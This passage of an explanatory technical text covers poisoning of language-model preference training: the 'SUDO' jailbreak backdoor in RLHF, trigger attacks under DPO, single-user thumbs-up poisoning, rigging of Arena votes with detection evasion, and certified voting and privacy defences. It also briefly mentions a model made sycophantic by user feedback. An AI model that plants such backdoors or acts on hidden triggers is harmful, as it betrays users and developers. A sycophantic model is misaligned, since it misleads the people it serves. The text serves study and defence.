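Developers also train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A rater usually can't write the text that the model learns from and can only choose the better of two answers or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, so an attacker has less control than they would by publishing web pages. But a set of ratings may hold only tens of thousands of items, so a few hundred false ones make up a much larger share than they would in a web crawl.

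### How ratings train an assistant

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* is

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*_b − *r*_a))

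Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Next, the assistant writes answers to many prompts and the reward model scores them. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. No person rates these answers, so a fault in the reward model can spread to subjects the raters never saw.

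### Poisoning the reward model and the assistant

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tested an attack in which a dishonest rater writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds the trigger "SUDO", and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The rater wants the assistant to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger. They simulated the attack by altering a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, and trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

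Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, was enough to reduce the smaller reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 73.3% to 42.5% when the prompt contained the trigger. Without the trigger, its accuracy did not fall, even with 10% of comparisons poisoned.

Backdooring the assistant took about ten times as much poisoned data. For both model sizes, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned. Poisoning 3% was enough if the assistant trained for two passes instead of one, or if the attacker concentrated on a single topic, murder, though the backdoor then worked poorly on other topics.

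The second stage reduces the effect of the poison for several reasons. An accuracy of 42.5% means the corrupted reward model favours the harmful answer only slightly more often than the harmless one, so it pushes the assistant only weakly towards harmful answers. More poison strengthens the reward model's wrong preferences. It also puts the trigger in more of the assistant's training prompts, because developers often reuse the raters' prompts at this stage. The attacker cannot write or label the assistant's answers there, so the assistant must produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reinforce it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false ratings because it already has to handle disagreement among honest raters.

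They conclude that the share of poison matters more than the number of poisoned prompts the assistant is trained on, since two passes at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%. But they never varied the size of the dataset, and a second pass only repeats the same prompts, so their tests don't show whether adding honest ratings would dilute the attack.

They call corrupting 5% of the comparisons probably impractical for an attacker, but that depends on how the work is divided. The 40 busiest annotators of INFOTABS, the dataset of table inferences, each did about 2.25% of the work on average. If a rating project divides its work as unevenly, three such people could supply more than 5% of the comparisons.

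### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly, making preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones than they were in the original model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on poisoned comparisons.

In one attack, 3% of the prompts ended with the trigger "What do you think?", and the preferred answer mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Averaged over the four subjects, the trigger raised the rate at which models mentioned the chosen subject by 0.7 to 81.9 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for the 14-billion-parameter model, while in the Yi 1.5 family the larger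 model was more resistant.

That attacker rewrites answers, which an ordinary rater can't do. The other attack is closer to what a rater could do, since it adds the trigger to 5% of the prompts and swaps the preferred and rejected answers. After the trigger, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty scores fell by at most 12. A variant of DPO designed to tolerate mislabelled comparisons did hardly better than DPO itself in a similar test, perhaps because its designers expected random mistakes rather than mistakes that all push the model in the same direction.

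The effect depended heavily on the trigger. For Llama 3 8B and Tesla, "What do you think?" raised the rate by 5.6 points and "please" by 6.7, but "SUDO" raised it by 96.6. Honest prompts often contain "please", and the preferred answers to them don't mention Tesla, so honest ratings can dilute that trigger but not "SUDO". However, "think" is also a common word, and it raised the rate by 56.8 points.

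Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share *r* from 0.01% to 5%. For the same model and subject, with the original trigger, they fitted the rate of mentions *f* with

ln *f* = 143.37 · *r* − 7.41

| Poisoned share of comparisons | Answers mentioning Tesla, by the formula |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

They take this relationship as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. But the formula suggests that, with this trigger, the first 1% of poison has almost no effect and nearly all the effect comes between 3% and 5%.

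A model can also learn to rank answers as the attacker wants without writing such answers. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes DPO training in which 10% of the comparisons favoured answers hostile to AI when the prompt was about AI. The models learned the poisoned preference, but it carried over only partly to their replies to new prompts. Rando and Tramèr's reward model and assistant differed in a similar way.

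*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives bounds on how many false comparisons an attacker must add to an existing DPO dataset to force a particular behaviour. It also proves that an optimal attack can consist of one comparison repeated many times. Removing exact duplicates would stop that attack, but probably not one that varies the comparison slightly.

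### One user's thumbs-up

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found a way for an ordinary chatbot user to choose the text that the model learns from. The user writes a false statement and a true one, then asks the chatbot to flip a coin and reply with the false one for heads or the true one for tails. Whenever the false statement comes up, the user gives it a thumbs-up. The coin flip matters because the model would learn little from a reward for an answer it was certain to give.

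They tested this on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using a training method that needs only single ratings instead of comparisons. Of 2,000 ratings, 200 came from the simulated attacker and promoted an invented African animal called a wag. The model chose the false claim in 5% of two-choice questions about the animal before the attack and in 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?". These test questions did not mention a coin, so the effect would reach other users. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

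Ordinary ratings gave little protection against poisoned ones. In a test with false financial news, 1,000 poisoned ratings led the model to choose the false headline 85% of the time when there were 2,000 ordinary ratings, and 73% of the time when there were 10,000. Without the poisoned ratings, the rates were 27% and 32%, respectively. A revised version of the paper gives the 73% for one poisoned rating per 100 ordinary ones, which would mean only 100 poisoned ratings, so the number needed is uncertain.

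The model's own writing was much harder to change. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animal or the false news, the model went back to its earlier answers in nearly all the set-ups they tried. In a preliminary test with half of 10,000 ratings poisoned, it repeated the false claims in 16% of its answers. Code was the exception. With 200 poisoned ratings in 2,000, 60% of the programs the model wrote for one task left out the check that a website is genuine. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

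They also describe the attack as comparably effective under DPO, but the effect they report is far weaker, at about 11% for two-way questions and 5% for open ones.

One person could easily give 200 ratings. These would make up a tenth of the training data if the developer used only 1,800 others, but a popular chatbot could collect far more. Whether a single user could affect a commercial product therefore depends on how the company selects ratings, and on whether an attack's success is determined by the number of malicious ratings or by their share of the data.

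Companies disclose little of what an outsider would need to work out how many false ratings an attack would take, such as how many ratings they used, how they weighted them and what they filtered out. According to Hilel and colleagues, OpenAI did disclose in April 2025 that user feedback had unexpectedly helped to produce a sycophantic model, one that flattered and agreed with people too readily. This shows that ratings can affect the model everyone uses, and can do harm even when nobody intends it.

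Ratings also reach developers through Arena, a public site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where visitors compare models. In May 2025, LMArena offered companies testing an unreleased model a sample of up to 20% of the votes. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, provides for sharing conversations with the makers of unreleased models to help improve those models. An anonymous visitor may therefore help train several companies' models.

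### Buying a place in a ranking

Arena's main product is a ranking. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then reveals the names. The site calculates each model's score with the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use.

Hiding the models' names is meant to stop people voting for a favourite, but an attacker can often tell which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simple classifier that counts the words in an answer and, given a suitable prompt, recognises a chosen model more than 95% of the time. The researchers then started with about 1.7 million real votes and simulated an attacker who votes only when the chosen model appears.

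| Move in the ranking | False votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

An attacker trying to promote one model spends most of the effort waiting for it to appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids this wait by using every pairing. Because the models' scores are all connected, an attacker can help a model by voting against the rival just above it, whichever model that rival is facing. With 20,000 votes, this raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on the chosen model. The abstract mentions success with only hundreds of votes, but the main experiments use 20,000.

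Much smaller changes can alter the top place if someone picks the right votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, changed the leader in a set of 57,477 votes by reversing three, removing five or adding nine. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of votes can be enough. These figures mostly show how close the leading models were. An outsider cannot reverse or delete other people's votes, and random changes hardly affected the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes on average when they required the new order to be statistically clear.

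In its May 2025 policy, LMArena listed its countermeasures: automatic checks for bots on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, detection of malicious users, removal of overused prompts, and a delay before publishing results so that staff can correct problems. It was also planning optional logins. The site had told the researchers who ran the 2025 simulation that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. According to its 2026 *FAQ*, Arena invites people to vote as often as they like and counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names.

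Such measures work by raising the price. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives the cost of an attack as

cost = (accounts needed × price of an account) + (actions × price of an action) + cost of the classifier

With no defences, the attacker pays only for the classifier, about $440. If the site rejects reused prompts, the attacker has to prepare a new one each time, at about $2.20. The 45,000 prompts needed to move from second place to first would then cost about $99,000. This defence doesn't stop a company promoting its own model, because it can hide a recognisable pattern in the model's answers.

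Looking for unusual voters works less well. On the other pairings, a statistical test can catch someone who votes at random but not someone who follows the published ranking. The site could publish slightly altered scores and look for accounts whose votes follow the alterations, though honest readers would then see a less accurate ranking. Min and colleagues found that an attacker could cut the detection rate to 20% by casting about a fifth of their votes normally, while losing less than 15% of the gain. Discarding votes for a clear underdog reduced the gain from nine or ten places to six or seven.

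### Checking the raters

Companies that pay raters can insert questions whose answers they already know. Someone who clicks at random has a 3% chance (1 in 32) of passing five such checks with two options each. These checks catch careless raters, but an attacker who lies only about prompts containing "SUDO" will pass every check that lacks that word.

Another method estimates reliability without known answers. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published it in 1979 for cases in which several doctors assess the same patients. In a simplified form, it works as follows:

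1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, *p*, as the share of questions on which they gave the provisional answer.
3. Repeat the vote, giving each rater a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and return to step 2 until the answers stop changing.

A rater with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 60% gets 0.4, so one rater at 90% can outvote five at 60%. The full method estimates separate error rates for each possible answer.

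It assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but colluding raters do not. Suppose three honest raters and two colluders answer four questions, and the correct answer is always A. Each honest rater makes one mistake, and the colluders always answer B.

| Question | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Both colluders | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A | A | B | B |
| 2 | A | B | A | B | B |
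| 3 | A | A | B | B | B |
| 4 | A | A | A | B | A |

The colluders match the majority on three of four questions, so their estimated accuracy is 75% and their weight is 1.1. Each honest rater matches it on only two, which gives an estimated accuracy of 50% and a weight of zero. Only the colluders' votes count in the next vote, so the answer to question 4 changes to B as well. The estimated accuracy is now 100% for the colluders and 25% for the honest raters. A simple majority vote got one question right, and the weighted vote gets none, even though most raters are honest and each honest rater is right on three of the four questions.

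A few questions with known answers would expose these colluders, but more patient colluders could answer honestly until they had a good record. Two raters with an estimated accuracy of 95% have a combined weight of 5.9, enough to outvote six honest raters whose accuracy is 70%.

All such methods also need several people to rate the same item. In the dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, the person who wrote each prompt also chose between the answers, so there was no second rating to compare. They point out that a developer could have someone else choose the answer. An honest second rater would normally pick the harmless answer, even when the prompt contained a trigger. Thumbs-up ratings are harder to check this way, because each is usually about a private conversation that no other user has seen.

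A developer can limit how many ratings it uses from each account without needing raters to overlap. With a limit of five, an attacker would need 40 accounts to supply the 200 ratings in the experiment by Hilel and colleagues. The protection then depends on how much an account costs, as it does with fake phones.

A site can also require agreement between people who usually disagree, as X's Community Notes does when it decides which notes to show. Suppose 80 raters usually vote one way and 20 the other. All 80 approve of answer P and none of the 20 do, while 50 of the 80 and 12 of the 20 approve of answer Q. P wins a simple vote by 80 to 62. If each answer's score is its approval rate in the group that likes it least, Q wins by 60% to 0%, and adding fake accounts to the larger group would not help P. However, 13 fake accounts that passed as members of the smaller group could approve P and reject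 Q. P would then win, with 13 of that group's 33 votes to Q's 12. To pass as members, the accounts would only have to vote as that group does on everything else.

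## Splitting the data and voting: limits that can be proved

Most of the thresholds measured so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack might need less poison. The proofs about Krum and related rules cover every attack, but they limit how far a round's combined update can drift, not how much the finished model's predictions can change. A certificate is a proof that a given prediction cannot change if at most a stated number of samples or contributors are corrupt, whatever the attacker does with them.

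### One sample, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained certificates for neural networks with a simple method:

1. Assign each training sample to one of many separate parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Show a new input to all the models and return the answer with the most votes.

Each sample is in only one part, so inserting or removing a sample changes at most one model and therefore at most one vote. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single bad sample lets the attacker choose that model's vote.

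Suppose 1,000 models vote on a photograph. "Cat" gets 600 votes, "dog" gets 250 and other answers share the rest. A poisoned sample can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the lead by two. After 174 insertions, "cat" still leads by 426 to 424. One more can produce a tie at 425. The method breaks ties by a fixed order of the classes, so "cat" is guaranteed to win after 175 insertions only if it comes before "dog". Altering an existing sample counts as a removal and an insertion, because the new version may belong in a different part, so a certificate of 174 covers 87 altered samples.

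The part a sample goes to must depend only on the sample's content. If the developer assigned samples to parts in turn, inserting one at the start would move every later sample to a different part and could change all the models. Levine and Feizi add up an image's pixel values, divide by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. They also fix the order of the samples and the random numbers used in training, so that training on the same part always produces the same model.

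The developer doesn't need clean data to calculate a certificate. If models trained on a suspicious dataset vote 600 to 250, every dataset within 174 insertions or removals of it would give the same answer. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made at most 174 such changes. The same reasoning applies to an input that contains a trigger, even if the developer doesn't know what the trigger is. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this protects against backdoors only if the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean data.

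### Certified numbers for images

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of insertions or removals at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy of a single part's model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
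|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, so a large one requires many models, each trained on little data. Digits are easy enough to classify that the vote is still accurate with 20 images per part. On CIFAR-10, the vote is wrong more than half the time with 50 photographs per part. The best certificate for photographs covers nine changes, or 0.018% of the dataset, and the vote is wrong on three in ten images even without an attack.

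These figures are pessimistic in one respect. Each test image has its own certificate, and the calculation assumes the attacker can use the whole poisoning budget against each image separately. A real attacker has to choose one set of poisoned data for all the images.

Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can change only labels, as when a worker labels images that the developer already holds. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs only the labels from its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this method raised the accuracy of the vote to 89.0% and certified half of the test images against 392 false labels. The method still assumes one false label can flip a model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates the worst case using information from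 inside the models.

### From samples to contributors

The certificate for the 600-to-250 vote covers 174 corrupt samples, but one contributor can supply more than that. Suppose a contributor supplies 500 samples and the developer assigns each sample separately to one of 1,000 parts. By chance, the samples would land in about 394 different parts, and an attacker who knows the assignment rule could adjust them to reach 500. Either way, that one contributor could overturn the vote. If the developer puts everything from a contributor into the same part, the same vote withstands 174 corrupt contributors, however much data each one sends.

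*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to federated learning. The server assigns each client to a group according to its user ID, which the client cannot change after registering, and each group trains its own shared model. The group can use any aggregation rule, even the plain average. A corrupt client may ruin its group's model, but that affects only one vote. In a test on MNIST with 1,000 clients in 500 groups, *FLCert* correctly classified 81% of test images and certified those predictions against 100 malicious clients. Each group had on average two clients and about 120 images, which would be far too few images for most tasks.

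The server needs only the sum of each group's updates, so the method could in principle work with secure aggregation, though a sum over two clients hides very little.

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao and colleagues, 2021) also introduced and analysed overlapping groups, with one model trained per group. To guarantee that corrupt clients cannot change the result, the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, must be more than twice the share of groups that contain a corrupt client. Six hospitals can form 15 pairs. One corrupt hospital belongs to five of them, so the lead must exceed two thirds, and at least 13 of the 15 models have to agree on a yes-or-no diagnosis. Two corrupt hospitals affect nine pairs, so no lead is large enough. If each hospital trains alone, the vote can withstand two corrupt hospitals when all six models agree, but each model learns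 from only one hospital's patients.

For web data, the developer could put all the data from each domain in the same part. The six lapsed domains that would have given an attacker about 41,000 images in LAION-400M could then change at most six votes. This would help much less against someone who posts comments on thousands of other people's sites, or against fake accounts in a federated system.

The methods that provide these guarantees lose a lot of accuracy. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, the plain average reached 86.6% accuracy and the 2021 voting method 74.2%. CRFL, which certifies a single model by limiting its parameters and adding noise, reached 64.1%. According to Cao and colleagues, its guarantee covers only one specific backdoor attack. Untargeted attacks by realistic numbers of phones lowered accuracy by about one point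 when the server only limited the length of updates. Voting would therefore reduce a keyboard's accuracy more than those attacks would. It makes more sense against backdoors, which can get past a limit on length.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

A certificate shows what one method can tolerate. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit for all methods. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs *n* clean samples to get a particular input right. Their conjecture is that, with a dataset of *N* samples, no defence can tolerate more than about

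*N* / *n*

poisoned samples, up to a constant factor. If a learner needs 1,000 samples and the dataset has 50,000, the limit is on the order of 50.

The reasoning is that if one sample in every *n* is poisoned, a random draw of *n* samples will contain one on average, so the attacker has contaminated even the smallest useful amount of data. Partitioning comes close to this limit because a developer can cut the dataset into *N*/*n* parts, each just large enough to learn from, and the attacker must then poison a fixed share of them. So if the conjecture is true, no defence can beat voting with the most efficient learner by more than a constant factor.

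Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three idealised tasks. One is memorisation, such as learning 1,000 words of an unknown language when knowing one word doesn't help with any other. A learner needs on the order of 1,000 random entries before it is likely to have seen a particular word. A dataset of 50,000 entries contains that word about 50 times, so changing about 50 entries is enough to defeat any method. The other two tasks are matching names to classes that the learner can already tell apart, and sorting points that come from bell-shaped clouds of equal spread. The proofs exclude learners that ignore their data, such as one that always gives the same answer. The limit is still a conjecture for photographs or language.

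It also suggests that defences could be improved by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues trained each part's model on randomly altered versions of its images, a standard technique called data augmentation. The models then reached the same accuracy with half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third of it on traffic signs. The data could therefore be split into more parts, and the number of changes tolerated roughly doubled for CIFAR-10 and more than tripled for traffic signs, with similar accuracy.

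Two papers also give full proofs of related limits on a model's average error when the attacker knows in advance which input the model will face. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and Karbasi, 2022) considers problems in which some allowed rule fits the clean data perfectly. The lowest error that any method can guarantee is then proportional to *d*η, where η is the corrupt share of the data and *d*, the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that the allowed rules can label in every possible way. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no rule is perfect, the unavoidable extra error is about √(*d*η). With *d* = 10 and 0.01% of the data corrupt, the two expressions are 0.1% and 3.2%, leaving out constants and logarithms.

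The conjecture may exaggerate the danger from untargeted attacks because it considers one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the poison needed for one input may have no effect on another, so a single set of poison may not be able to spoil them all.

### Which honest data count

All these limits grow with the amount of honest data, whereas about 250 documents were enough for a gibberish backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text. This is partly because *N*/*n* is the most that the best defence could achieve, and ordinary training on the whole dataset may achieve far less. The difference also depends on how much of the honest data is relevant to the input under attack.

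Chornomaz and colleagues derive their lower limit from a game in which the learner has to predict a toss of one of several coins. Each coin has its own bias, so tosses of one coin don't help predict another. Suppose the dataset records 10,000 tosses of 100 coins, about 100 for each. An attacker who knows which coin comes next can falsify 50 of its tosses, which is 0.5% of the dataset but about half of that coin's record. If the developer collects ten times as many tosses of every coin, the attacker has to falsify 500 to get the same share, but 50 are still enough if the developer collects more tosses of only the other 99 coins.

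The formula *N*/*n* behaves the same way. In the earlier bridge example, one honest document in a million gives the opening date, so a learner needs about a million documents to find it. In a dataset of a billion, *N*/*n* is about 1,000, roughly the number of honest documents that mention the date. Adding a billion documents on unrelated subjects doubles both *N* and *n*, so the limit does not change.

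Honest contributors' text does not contain the trigger, so adding more of it does not protect ordinary training. But honest text does teach a model how to respond to the rest of the prompt, and a defence that stops the trigger from affecting the output could make use of that. Voting does this as long as most of the models have not learned the backdoor.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

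A developer can also limit each contributor's influence by adding randomness to the training. Differential privacy does this to hide whether any one person took part. In the user-level version for federated learning, the server shortens any contributor's update that exceeds a fixed maximum length and adds random noise to the sum. As a result, if two sets of contributors differ in one member, the probability of any outcome differs between them by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee.

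With *k* corrupt contributors, the factor becomes

e^(*k*ε)

Leaving δ aside, when ε = 1, one corrupt contributor can multiply a probability by at most 2.7, but five can multiply it by up to 148. Five could therefore raise the probability of a harmful answer from 0.01% to about 1.5%. If the probability started at 1%, the guarantee would not rule out a rise to 100%. When ε = 0.1, it would take 50 corrupt contributors to reach the same factor.

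The factor depends on the number of corrupt contributors, not their share. Honest contributors still help indirectly, because the same noise disturbs an average over many people less, so a large system can use a smaller ε and still be accurate.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, turned this guarantee into a certificate. Attackers can at worst divide the model's confidence in the leading answer by e^(*k*ε) and multiply its confidence in the runner-up by the same factor. Without δ, the prediction is therefore safe as long as

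*k* < ln(*F*₁ / *F*₂) / 2ε

where *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the two confidences, averaged over the randomness of training. With confidences of 90% and 10% and ε = 0.63, the right side is 1.7, so the certificate covers one corrupt contributor.

In a test with 200 users, the model only had to distinguish the digits 0 and 1. The largest number of corrupt users that any prediction was certified to withstand was about four, at ε = 0.63, with 97% accuracy on clean data. Less noise weakened the guarantee and more noise made the model less confident, so either change reduced the number. Differences between users' data reduced it further. Even this modest certificate took a great deal of computing, because Xie and colleagues averaged 1,000 trained models to estimate the confidences.

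*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google pretrained entirely with differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. One sequence can therefore change a probability by a factor of up to 7.4, and five by a factor of up to 22,000. A contributor may have written thousands of sequences, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times. The 250 documents of the gibberish experiment would fill about 410 sequences, too many for the guarantee to give a useful limit. Google used differential privacy to stop the model from memorising personal information, and the team detected no memorised text.

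The privacy made the model less capable. It answered 11.2% of a set of trivia questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On a test of common sense, it scored 39.1% against 61.0%. The team judges the model to be about as useful overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. The large loss on trivia is expected, because a model that a few documents cannot influence will also fail to learn facts that only a few documents contain.

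### Certificates for language models

Voting is harder to apply to text than to images. A changed word alters everything the model writes after it, and there are far too many possible answers to count votes for each. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) addresses this by having the models vote on one token at a time and all continue from the winning token.

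Stability guarantees that an attacker cannot change the text at all. Validity guarantees that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful text, and is often easier to achieve. In the earlier vote of 600 to 250, an attacker must change about 175 votes to make some other answer win. To make a chosen answer with no votes win, the attacker must move 301 votes to it from the leader, leaving the leader with 299.

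In their largest experiment, on an assistant that calls software tools, they divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. For half of the test requests, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant issue a different valid tool call, which is almost the maximum for 500 models. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The certificate covers wrong choices as well as right ones. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 for a single model, though a developer with enough processors could run them side by side.

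All 500 copies also started from the same pretrained model. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and a backdoor in the pretrained model could control every vote.

Certificates for preference training were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker split a public set of comparisons from Anthropic into 20 parts and trained three models with one to four billion parameters. With the best voting rule, they could guarantee that one changed comparison would not alter about the first eight tokens of an answer. With nine changed comparisons, the guarantee covered only about one token. In the experiments by Rando and Tramèr, putting a backdoor in an assistant required about 2,100 false comparisons, so the models can probably withstand more corruption than these certificates guarantee.

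Voting did much better against an actual attack. When 10% of the comparisons were poisoned to make a model mention Tesla, the attack's success rate on one model fell from 48.9% with ordinary training to 5.7% with 20 voting copies. The poisoned share was still about 10% in each part, but each copy was trained on only about a twentieth as many poisoned examples. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that smaller number from the effect of the vote, which suppresses any answer that only a minority of the copies give.

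Certification is far less practical for pretraining. To certify an answer against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 501 models that all agree. The largest standard dataset in the gibberish experiments had 260 billion tokens, so each model would get about 520 million. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the model trained on the whole dataset had 13 billion.

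A developer who doesn't need a proof might manage with far fewer parts. If each model must train on about 250 poisoned documents to learn a backdoor, an attacker facing 11 models would have to plant about 1,500 documents, divided among six of the parts, to control the vote. Each model would still train on an eleventh of the data. This estimate extrapolates from experiments on single models, and it would be too high if the attacker found a backdoor that a model can learn from fewer documents.
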